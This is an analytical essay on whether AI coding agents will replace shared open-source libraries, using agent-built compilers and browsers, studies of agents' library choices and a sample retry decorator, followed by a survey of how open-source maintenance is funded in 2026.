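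## Replacing shared libraries with generated code

Blanchard published his rewrite of chardet, but Danjou expects ordinary developers to have AI rewrite libraries for their own programs and keep the code private. He calls this "the rebuild reflex". As evidence that it has become realistic, he cites a C compiler from Anthropic and a web browser he credits to OpenAI, both large programs written by AI agents.

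### Large programs that agents have written

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote one for the C language in February 2026, working for two weeks without internet access. Their compiler can build Linux, the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

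Danjou is wrong about who made the browser. It was a project of Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on it at once for about a week. Lin also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models were the best at such long tasks, which may explain Danjou's mistake. Cursor published the code on GitHub as FastRender (Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

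Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, came closer to replacing a widely used framework, Vercel's Next.js. It wanted sites built with Next.js to run easily on its own servers. According to Gergely, in *The Pulse*, one engineer working with an AI model took a week to build vinext, which imitates most of the framework. Cloudflare said customers were already running vinext in production, but much further down in its announcement it explained that it meant a beta version of one government site. Vercel's chief executive called vinext insecure, and Gergely agreed that it wasn't ready for production.

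The Craft suite of October 2026 is much larger than any of these. The table compares Craft after 12 days of public work with the other three when they were announced.

| Program | What it imitates | Cost and time | Lines of code | Known limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's C compiler | GCC | Just under $20,000, two weeks | 100,000 | Produces slower programs than GCC does with its optimisations off; needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux |
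| FastRender | Web browsers in general | Cost not given, about a week | Over 1 million | Lin lists none |
| vinext | Next.js | $1,100, one week | 67,000 | Covers 94% of the Next.js programming interface; no testing with heavy traffic |
| Craft suite | 12 commercial programs | Cost not given, 12 days | 2.6 million | Its own roadmaps put the median program at 50% ready for real work |

These projects show that code has become very cheap to produce. They are weaker evidence that people will stop using shared software, because someone who needs a C compiler can still get a better one for free.

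The compiler and vinext also relied on the projects they imitated. Carlini used GCC's tests and, when the agents got stuck on Linux, had GCC compile most of the files so that the agents could find the ones their own compiler got wrong. Cloudflare thanked the Next.js team for the documentation and tests that made vinext possible. Gergely expects Cloudflare to use AI to copy future changes to Next.js, which would require Vercel to keep making them. Even Grimstad, who doubts that people will stop reusing code, accepts that AI may be able to write software from a precise specification with a thorough test suite.

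### Tenacity and its 30-second substitute

Small libraries are a fairer test of Danjou's prediction. Programs often fail to reach a server for a moment and succeed if they try again. Danjou's library tenacity handles those repeated attempts. Danjou says anyone can now ask Claude for "a retry decorator with exponential backoff and jitter" and have something good enough in 30 seconds. A decorator is a wrapper that changes how a function behaves. This one does what the prompt asks:

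```python
import functools, random, time

def retry(attempts=5, base=1, cap=60, errors=(Exception,)):
    def decorate(func):
        @functools.wraps(func)
        def wrapper(*args, **kwargs):
            for n in range(attempts):
                try:
                    return func(*args, **kwargs)
                except errors:
                    if n == attempts - 1:
                        raise
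                    time.sleep(random.uniform(0, min(cap, base * 2**n)))
        return wrapper
    return decorate
```

The wrapper tries up to five times. The maximum wait doubles after each failure, from one second to eight (exponential backoff). The actual wait is a random length up to that maximum (jitter), so that thousands of programs that failed together don't all retry at the same moment.

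The code works for ordinary functions but has at least two faults that a quick test could miss. It never retries Python's asynchronous functions, because their errors appear only when the program waits for their result, and by then the wrapper has finished. It also treats every error as temporary, so a programmer who misspells a variable name could wait up to 15 seconds to see the error message.

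Tenacity handles asynchronous functions and has options for limiting the total time, logging each failure, and retrying when a call returns a bad value instead of an error. A developer who knows to ask for these features can have an AI add them to the generated code. Neither Tenacity nor the generated code can detect whether an action is safe to repeat. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry may charge the customer twice.

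In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) made a more careful substitute for tenacity. They used language models to help rewrite popular Python libraries as 44 single-file modules that depend only on Python's standard library. They tested the modules by running them and the original libraries on the same inputs and comparing the results. Simple modules, such as retry code, usually took fewer than 200 lines and one or two rounds with the AI. Their substitute for tenacity adds 1/36 as much overhead to each call as the original, although few users would notice this when the call goes over a network.

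About two-thirds of the generated files run at least half as fast as the originals. The worst results came from replacing libraries that depend on C code for their speed. The replacement for PNG images is 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow, the standard Python library for images. For the largest files, a person also had to design the structure before the AI was much use. So Danjou is right about retry code, but his example is weak evidence that generated code can replace libraries for image processing or networking.

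### Which libraries are worth replacing

Some programmers wanted fewer libraries for reasons unrelated to maintainers giving up. In *Build It Yourself*, published in January 2025, Ronacher complained about the constant updates that libraries bring. His example was terminal_size, a Rust package that finds the size of a text window. It had gone through 26 releases and brought in three or four other packages, while his own ten-year-old version still worked without any updates.

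Ronacher said ChatGPT or Cursor could write such a function faster than he could work out how to use a library. He wasn't worried about rare cases that might never come up in his program. But he wanted to keep libraries that solve hard problems, such as drawing graphics or handling internet protocols.

Danjou took up this advice in a later post, *How Much Of A Library Do You Actually Use?*, after attackers had put malicious code into a series of npm packages. He recommends measuring which parts of each library a program runs, and says the share is well below 20% for most libraries. He gives no measurements, and admits that he keeps postponing the test on his own company's program. Ding and Stevens cite a study that found something similar, with the average Python project leaving over 70% of its libraries' code unused.

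A library may be worth keeping even if a program uses little of it. The 1% that a program uses may check security certificates or login tokens, and a mistake there could let in an attacker. Danjou would also keep the part of dateutil, a Python date library, that handles time zone changes, because writing that himself would mean "guaranteeing a future incident". In February he had said date parsing might now be a weekend project. In the later post, he argues much more narrowly for writing your own code when it fits on one screen.

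In *Does that dependency spark joy?*, a developer named Duke describes having Claude build a private substitute for the features needed from Metabase, a tool for exploring data, which saved $120 a month. Duke prefers to avoid libraries that merely wrap a function programmers already have, but was happy to keep the complex libraries behind the company's text editor.

### Whether AI makes maintenance cheap too

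One objection is that generated code lacks curl's 20 years of fixes. Danjou replies that AI also reduces the work of maintaining code. He has since added the condition that automated checks must cover the new code, because AI introduces errors of its own.

Carlini's experience supports the objection. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke parts of the compiler that had worked. He added stricter automated tests but still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limits. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code.

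That compiler came from a February model, and newer models are much more capable. In September, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks in established Python libraries. Each task had five consecutive requests, and the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

| | First request | Fifth request |
| --- | --- | --- |
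| Relevant existing code that agents read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Tasks with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents passed almost as many tests at the end as at the start, but they often failed to reuse functions, even ones they had written and just reread. When two parts of a program do the same job, someone has to fix any fault in both, and may find only one. The study didn't use the strongest models then available, and it made only five requests, far fewer than a library receives over its lifetime. Still, within those five it found the kind of problem that makes old code expensive to maintain.

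Agents also have a mixed record of maintaining the libraries a program already uses. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.5% of the versions agents added or updated to had known security flaws, compared with 1.6% for people. Agents' changes introduced 98 more flaws than they removed, while people's removed 1,316 more than they introduced. The people may have been doing different work, with some fixing security problems on purpose.

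The strongest evidence for Danjou is curl, where AI tools found and helped fix dozens of flaws in 2026. However, those fixes reached everyone who uses curl, so AI has made shared code easier to maintain too. A private substitute improves only if its owner runs similar tools on it. A developer's choice depends on whether their own small function takes less work than keeping up with a library's updates. It may well do for retry code, but it almost certainly doesn't for a program like curl, which has to deal with other people's servers and with attackers.

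### What coding agents choose

Many developers now let an agent decide whether to use a library or write the code itself. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that agents had sent to popular projects. Agents added code that imports an outside library in 21.8% of them, usually one the project already used, and added a new library in only 1.3%. The study can't show how often agents wrote code for something a library could have done, and it has no figures for pull requests written by people.

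In the same collection of pull requests, Singla and colleagues found that 45% of agents' changes to a project's list of libraries were additions and 29.5% were removals. They counted over ten times as many additions as Twist and Zhang did, so the totals depend heavily on the method. Neither study suggests that agents were stripping libraries out of existing projects in 2025.

New projects give agents more freedom. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, published in February 2026, Ong and Vikati gave Claude requests such as "add caching" in four small starter projects, without naming any tool. Claude wrote its own code in 12% of the cases where its choice was clear. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July, repeated the requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and the share rose to 21.4%.

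The increase varied by task. For caching, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, the share of custom code rose from 0% with the oldest model to 57% with Fable. For checking what people type into web forms, custom code replaced React Hook Form, an open source library, as the most common choice. Fable never wrote its own payment system, and it still chose Tailwind for 63% of styling requests, down from 68%.

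This is the best evidence that agents are starting to do what Danjou predicts, but it has limits. Some categories had fewer than 30 answers. Many of the alternatives were paid services, not libraries. Amplifying also sells similar tests to companies that make such tools. Ong and Vikati counted some code that uses libraries as "custom", such as Python login code that uses passlib. About a third of Fable's custom solutions named a product to switch to later, and every cache it wrote named the Redis database.

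Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, say that no controlled experiment has yet explained these choices. They plan to test whether a written instruction to prefer or avoid libraries changes what agents do. If it does, companies could reverse the trend with a line in a settings file. Lulla and Zhang also cite a study in which eight language models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases, the opposite of what Danjou fears.

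### Whether people share what they generate

People still share generated code, though Danjou asks why anyone would. Anthropic, Cursor, Cloudflare and the makers of Craft all published theirs, and people are publishing new packages faster than before. Ding and Stevens set out to remove shared libraries, but they released their 44 files with version numbers and a command for fetching updates, which left them maintaining a collection of shared libraries.

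Private code is much harder to count, and companies that want publicity are unlikely to be typical. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports a 2026 survey of 13,338 developers about the software they build for use at work, in which 77% said they wrote small scripts and 63% said they wrote internal tools for their team. Most of this code probably stays private, but such code did before AI too.

Developers lose little when nobody publishes a function they can generate in 30 seconds, but the lack of shared corrections is a bigger loss. A thousand developers using the retry function above would each have to discover that it ignores asynchronous functions, whereas a library's maintainer could fix that once for all of them.

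### How usage can rise at the same time

Danjou's essay starts from the fact that library use is rising. This can happen even while generated code replaces some libraries, because AI also leads people to write more programs. In Amplifying's tests, existing tools made up 89% of the choices with the oldest model and about 79% with Fable, a relative drop of 12%. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the number of new public projects on GitHub rose by 67% in a year. If both figures applied to real use, the number of new projects using existing tools would rise by almost 50% (0.88 × 1.67 ≈ 1.47).

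Caching tools would have about 28% fewer new users despite the extra projects, because their share fell from 100% to 43%. This is only an illustration, since many new projects are abandoned experiments. But it shows how the total can grow while the tools that are easiest to replace decline.

Download counts may not show that decline for a long time, because they include libraries that other libraries bring in. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that JavaScript projects written by agents installed an average of 11.4 packages for each one they listed. Some listed three and installed over 140. If a popular framework depends on tenacity, everyone who installs the framework also downloads tenacity, even if Claude wrote their own retry code. Tenacity's 240 million monthly downloads therefore neither support nor contradict Danjou's sense that developers are choosing it less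 often.

The difference between easy and hard libraries also limits the damage in Danjou's cycle. If the maintainer of a retry library quits, its users can replace it in an afternoon. If a library is as hard to replace as curl, its users will stay, and it will still need a maintainer. The greater danger is probably with libraries in between, such as date libraries, where a generated version may pass every test and then fail when the clocks change.

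## Who pays for open source now

A date library stays correct only if someone keeps working on it, and that person needs either an income or a reason to work for free. Danjou thinks the income is disappearing. Tailwind's lost sales support him, but most of the money behind open source comes from employers, who pay staff to write and maintain code, and never came from selling things to people who read documentation.

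*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites a 2024 survey that estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' working time. No comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The newer figures cover donations and grants, which are far smaller.

### Donations and grants in 2026

GitHub Sponsors, which lets anyone pay a maintainer through GitHub, has brought in more than $100 million since 2019, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. Mitchell (2026) reported the milestone in July in *GitHub Sponsors tops USD $100 million for open source*. The first $10 million took nearly two years and the most recent $10 million took five months, a rate of about $24 million a year. Donations grew even though Microsoft, which owns GitHub, seemed to have lost interest in the programme. In January, Whitacre (2026) complained in *Another year, another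 $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* that Microsoft had "mothballed" it and stopped adding features as it shifted to AI.

If $24 million a year were shared equally among the 70,000 maintainers and organisations that GitHub Sponsors supports, each would get about $340, so most probably receive very little. A few receive far more. Caleb Porzio, who created the web tools Livewire and Alpine.js, says sponsorships let him quit his job and work on them full time.

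Companies that join the Open Source Pledge, which launched in October 2024, promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. By late November 2026 they had paid $9.2 million, according to Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies*. Half of that came in the past year, so payments have been roughly level since the launch. The list has 37 companies, which together employ only about 800 developers. Four of them (Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit) provided two-thirds of the year's money, based on multiplying each company's developers by its payment per developer. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its budget for paying maintainers from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026).

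The Open Source Endowment is modeled on university endowments. It invests donations permanently and aims to spend 5% of the fund each year. *Our Mission* puts the fund at $777,000, from 117 donors. That allows about $39,000 a year, enough for seven of the roughly $5,000 grants the endowment plans to make.

AI companies and governments can give larger sums. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and two of their subsidiaries. The NSF, the American government's science funding agency, has awarded eight teams up to $1.5 million each for similar work. In June, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). In the strategy, the Commission promises around €2 billion over seven years for critical projects, according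 to Dries Buytaert's *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* on dri.es.

The table converts these figures to rough yearly amounts. Some money counts twice, because Pledge members also pay through GitHub Sponsors.

| Source | Approximate amount per year | Does it depend on people visiting the project? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers, mostly through staff time | $7.7 billion (2024 estimate) | No |
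| GitHub Sponsors | $24 million | Partly, since individual donors have to know about it |
| Open Source Pledge | $4.6 million | Mostly not |
| Linux Foundation security grants | $12.5 million, given once | No |
| NSF security grants | Up to $6 million for two years | No |
| EU Open Source Strategy | €286 million (planned) | No |
| Open Source Endowment | $39,000 | No |
| Sales of components, courses and similar products | Unknown | Usually |

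Sponsorship can reach projects that nobody at the sponsoring company has heard of. Half of the $750,000 Sentry gave in 2025 went through thanks.dev, a service that works out which libraries a company's software uses and divides the money among their maintainers. A library deep in Sentry's code could receive a payment even if an AI agent had installed it.

### Whether funding is falling

Donations are not falling. But a 1% drop in employers' contributions would remove $77 million a year, nearly twice what GitHub Sponsors, the Pledge and the Linux Foundation's grants provide together. Without a new estimate of staff time, nobody can say whether total funding has risen or fallen since 2024.

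Companies could end up contributing less to open source or more. They are advertising far fewer jobs for programmers than when ChatGPT came out, and a smaller staff may have less time for shared code. But agents let each employee do more, and companies still depend on open source libraries.

Danjou's case is strongest on sales, since Tailwind and Laracasts both reported trouble. However, Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to Linux Foundation research in which 72% of commercial open source companies said AI had affected them positively overall. A survey of companies still in business misses the ones that failed, and companies with a hosted product may have answered very differently from a small team selling templates. Still, the result makes it hard to treat Tailwind as typical of companies that earn money from open source.

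A steady income also covers less of a project's work if that work grows. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning in a publication of the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that coding tools add review work while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. Security reports to curl have far more than doubled since 2024, so even a doubled budget would leave its maintainers with less money per report.

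AI may also change what the money is useful for. ESLint, a widely used tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, ended its programme for paying contributors in November. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) links the decision to AI's effect on collaboration. Paying outsiders for code makes less sense when AI makes code easy to produce and maintainers have little time to review it.

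### Danjou's second forecast

In February, Danjou wrote that open source was dying. He revises this in *Open Source After the Extraction*: "Open source isn't dying. It's being industrialized." He expects plenty of good software, perhaps better than before, but from companies that treat it as part of their supply chain.

He predicts different outcomes depending on who runs the project. Individuals and small teams who live on income from documentation, courses or sponsorship will lose it, and will either stop or go to work for a company that needs the code. Large companies will continue to publish code because it serves their strategy. Meta, for example, gives away the AI software PyTorch so that others build on its standards. Volunteers will still start projects because starting is fun, but they will have less reason to maintain a project nobody responds to.

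This version is easier to defend than the first because it doesn't require total funding to fall. Much of the change it describes predates AI, though AI may be speeding it up. Danjou himself says that companies have been hiring maintainers for over 20 years, and the 2024 survey found that employees' time was already the main contribution before coding agents were common.

Danjou groups sponsorship with documentation and courses as failing, but the figures don't support this. GitHub Sponsors is growing, and within months of the layoffs, sponsors were covering all of Tailwind Labs' expenses. He is also too confident that companies will pay for whatever they depend on. He names curl among the projects funded for this reason, yet no worried company bought a support contract in response to curl's month without security reports.

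### When companies take over projects

Danjou cites Astro, a tool for building websites, as an example of a small project that a larger company absorbed. Cloudflare bought the company behind it in January 2026. In such cases, he writes, "the project lives, the repo stays public, but the community becomes an afterthought."

Garbutt counted steep rises in both Astro's issues and its pull requests in the first half of 2026, so people evidently stayed involved with the project after the sale. This is only a partial test, because the counts include activity by Cloudflare's own staff and AI agents and don't measure whether outsiders still influence Astro's design. Half a year is also a short time to judge a new owner.

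Companies have taken on the teams behind several open-source projects. Willison (2026), in *322 posts tagged “open-source”*, records that Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025 and that the developers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, joined the AI company Hugging Face in February. Shopify took on the Tailwind team in September.

These takeovers had different causes. Bun's company had no revenue but still had plenty of the $26 million it had raised from investors. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, said that joining Anthropic let it skip working out how to make money. Bun fits Danjou's prediction that companies will absorb useful projects, but not his explanation that AI took away the projects' income. Anthropic's Claude Code already ran on Bun, so Anthropic had a direct interest in keeping it working.

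Maintainers can also avoid a takeover by making their project a non-profit. Mitchell Hashimoto did this with Ghostty in December 2025 so that nobody could sell it or use it for private gain. But he had already made his fortune at HashiCorp, and few maintainers can afford to give up the chance of a sale.

Company ownership doesn't guarantee that code stays open, which is a problem for Danjou's expectation that corporate projects will survive as open source. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026. In a discussion transcribed in apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), its representative blamed AI's growing ability to find security holes and said the company had to protect its customers. The company behind MinIO, a file storage system, archived the open source version in favour of a proprietary one. Users of a company's open source product may be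 more at risk from a change in the company's strategy than from a maintainer losing motivation.

### Whether cheaper development helps independent projects

Some programmers expect AI to strengthen small projects. In *For a new golden age of FOSS*, the blogger ogirardot argues that established software companies were safe mainly because a rival needed years of work and a funded team. He says AI reduces the work and money needed for everyone, but a company still has to earn back what it spends, while a free project only has to become useful enough to attract contributors. He compares this to the 1990s, when the internet made software cheap to distribute and helped Linux compete with commercial systems.

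The best example ogirardot gives is ArtifactKeeper, a free alternative to the expensive systems that companies use to store packages. It began on 15 January 2026 and listed support for more than 45 package formats by 22 February. That shows how quickly one person can now start an ambitious project, but it isn't evidence that the project will last, and ogirardot hadn't yet tested whether it worked well.

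The forecast also omits running costs. A free project has no investors to repay, but it still needs someone to handle security reports in its fifth year. Cheap development also helps the next competitor, who can copy ArtifactKeeper as easily as it imitated its predecessors. ogirardot accepts that AI-written contributions tire out reviewers, but calls this a governance problem that better rules and tools can solve.

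apenwarr, who runs the network security company Tailscale, describes one such tool. An AI reviews each incoming pull request and sends it back for corrections, several times if necessary, so that the maintainer sees only good changes and decides whether they suit the project. He says maintainers started out because they enjoyed building things with other people, and that AI could remove the tedious 90% of the job. The maintainer would have to set this up, however, and somebody would have to pay for the AI. He also expects the best models to become much more expensive.

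Bleasel is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks users have always valued the community, the hosted version, the maintainers' years of learning about the problem, and the ability to inspect and fix the code more than the code itself, which anyone could copy. An agent can reproduce the code in a week, but not users' trust in the people who run the project. This helps established projects more than new ones, and it leaves open how a trusted maintainer of a small library gets paid.

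So far, cheaper development has produced more projects. It is too early to know whether Danjou is right about how many of them will have an independent maintainer in a few years.

### What AI companies have given

AI companies made several contributions to open source between December 2025 and March 2026, and most of the cash was for security.

| Date | Contribution | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, became founding members of a foundation for AI agent standards, at a listed price of $350,000 each | Cash for shared standards |
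| January 2026 | Anthropic promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years | Cash, with an emphasis on security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic offered maintainers six months of its Claude Max plan | Free use of a product |
| March 2026 | Five AI and cloud companies gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation | Cash for security |

The February offer covered Anthropic's $200-a-month plan. Applicants had to be main maintainers or core members of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly npm downloads, and to have worked on it in the previous three months. Anthropic also invited applications from others who maintained something many projects quietly depended on. It would accept up to 10,000 people, according to Willison.

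At list price each place was worth $1,200, so the whole offer was worth up to $12 million. It would have cost Anthropic less to provide, and some maintainers would probably become paying customers when the six months ended. A subscription isn't income, but it could help maintainers with the kind of reviewing that apenwarr describes. The download rule counted only npm, so a maintainer of a popular Python library had to qualify through stars or ask for an exception, even though download counts are usually better than stars at revealing buried libraries.

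The Python money is more flexible. It also supports the foundation's grants, its paid developers and PyPI itself.

The Linux Foundation's March grants go to two of its security programmes, which help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated security reports. Amazon said it contributed $2.5 million of the total. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, supported the plan but warned that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He also wanted help with sorting and processing the reports. The companies funding the grants are trying to reduce a burden that their own products helped create, although those products also find real faults.

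The amounts are small beside the companies' income from coding tools. Claude Code reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic's gift to the Python foundation equals less than 0.1% of that per year. Two smaller AI coding companies, CodeRabbit and Bolt, belong to the Open Source Pledge, but none of the companies behind the leading models does. CodeRabbit pays $12,000 for each of its 50 developers, six times the pledge's minimum.

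Most of the people LeadDev interviewed thought AI companies had no duty to pay. Carlos Rolo of the data storage company NetApp said that anyone may use open code and that the companies that benefit from a framework should support it. This is a reasonable reading of the licences, but AI companies also benefit, because their agents are more useful when the libraries they install work. That gives the companies a practical reason to pay even if they owe nothing.

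### Sharing subscription revenue

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* proposes turning that interest into a regular income for maintainers. The plan follows Spotify, which pools subscribers' money and pays musicians according to how often people play their songs. An AI company would record which packages its agents load, set aside part of its subscription revenue, and divide it among the maintainers. According to the paper, collecting audited records would be cheap and wouldn't intrude much on users' privacy, because coding assistants already identify the packages they import.

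If Claude Code's makers had shared 5% of $1 billion, maintainers would have received $50 million a year, about twice what they currently receive through GitHub Sponsors. The 5% is only an illustration, since the economists don't propose a percentage. Their 84% bound can't be converted into one because nobody has put a dollar value on what direct users bring.

Counting use fairly would be difficult. JavaScript projects written by agents install about 11 packages for every one they list. Paying for every installed package would send much of the money to small pieces of code buried inside other libraries, while paying only for listed ones would leave out some of the neglected infrastructure that most needs support. Paying by download would also favor packages that companies download repeatedly through automated rebuilds.

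Any formula for dividing a shared pool of subscription money would attract cheating. Shen and colleagues raised a package's downloads fivefold with just a script, and they had no financial reason to do it. Someone could instruct an agent to load their own package all day and collect money from everyone else's subscriptions. Maintainers could also split one library into 20 to be paid 20 times.

One defence against fake use would be to divide each subscriber's money only among the packages their agents used. If 5% of subscription money went to packages, a cheat with a $200 subscription could direct at most $10 to their own package and would lose at least $190. This would make fake use unprofitable, but it wouldn't stop maintainers from splitting up libraries.

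The scheme also wouldn't address much of Danjou's complaint. If a model writes retry code instead of installing tenacity, no package loads and Danjou gets nothing. A fee for each installation could make this worse by giving AI companies a reason to have their agents avoid libraries. A fixed share of revenue wouldn't create that incentive, because the company would pay the same total either way.

Getting companies to agree may be the hardest part. The economists say the plan requires AI providers to coordinate but doesn't require new technology. A company that paid alone would have higher costs than its rivals, who would benefit from the same well-maintained libraries for free. Current open source licences give maintainers little power to demand payment. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, which produces no subscription revenue to share. No major AI company seems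 to have adopted the plan.

Even a successful scheme might pay large companies for projects that already have staff, such as React, unless it excluded them. A monthly payment from Anthropic also wouldn't replace the conversations with users that Danjou says kept him going.

### Sponsorship, public money and hosting

Corporate sponsorship is already in place, but companies can stop at any time. So few of them give through the Pledge that losing Sentry would cut its yearly total by more than a fifth. Max Corbani, an investor whom LeadDev interviewed, welcomed Tailwind's new sponsors but advised projects to "own your destiny". Jeffrey Paul of the digital agency Fueled pointed out that many critical projects have no company behind them and no time for marketing. Services like thanks.dev reduce that problem, but only for libraries that a paying company uses.

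An endowment would provide steadier money, since it invests donations and spends only the returns, but it needs a large fund. At 5% a year, one salary of $100,000 requires $2 million, more than twice what the Open Source Endowment has. FOSS Force (2026) adds that if the investments lose value, the fund will probably have to recover before it can make grants. Linuxiac's *Open Source Endowment Launches to Fund Critical FOSS Infrastructure* reports that the endowment supports only non-profit projects, so a company like Tailwind Labs couldn't apply.

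Governments can afford much more, and they have a good reason to pay for software that everyone uses but nobody has to buy. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* cites a 2021 study estimating that each euro of public investment in open source returns four to five euros to Europe's economy. OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for such funding, co-wrote the study, so the estimate deserves some caution. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) asks for a European fund of at least €350 million over seven years, modelled on Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays to maintain open source infrastructure.

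The Commission's €2 billion is almost six times that request. Buytaert, who welcomed the strategy, calculates that the money equals only about three days of Europe's spending on mostly American software and services. The strategy is not a law. Its main purpose is to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, so it could favour replacements for American products over a small library that programmers everywhere use.

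Maintainers also have to compete for grants. In August, NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that distributes EU funds, announced grants for 60 of 599 proposals. The other applicants had spent time on proposals and received nothing. NLnet's *NGI0 Commons Fund* is now closed to new applications, so even successful applicants may need to find other funding when their grants end.

Maintainers who sell hosting don't have to rely on donors or apply for funding. Private Packagist hosts private PHP packages for businesses, and its subscriptions help pay for Packagist, the public registry, and Composer, the free tool that installs packages from it. The company behind it has eight employees, although Danjou thinks only large companies can do this. Customers pay for a service that has to keep running, so they still have a reason to subscribe when an agent reads the documentation for them.

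But a maintainer who sells hosting has to find customers and answer to them, and Danjou is right that "not everyone wants to be a product person". Larger cloud companies may also offer the same service. Many libraries have nothing to host. Tenacity, for example, runs inside other people's programs, so Danjou couldn't sell it as a service.
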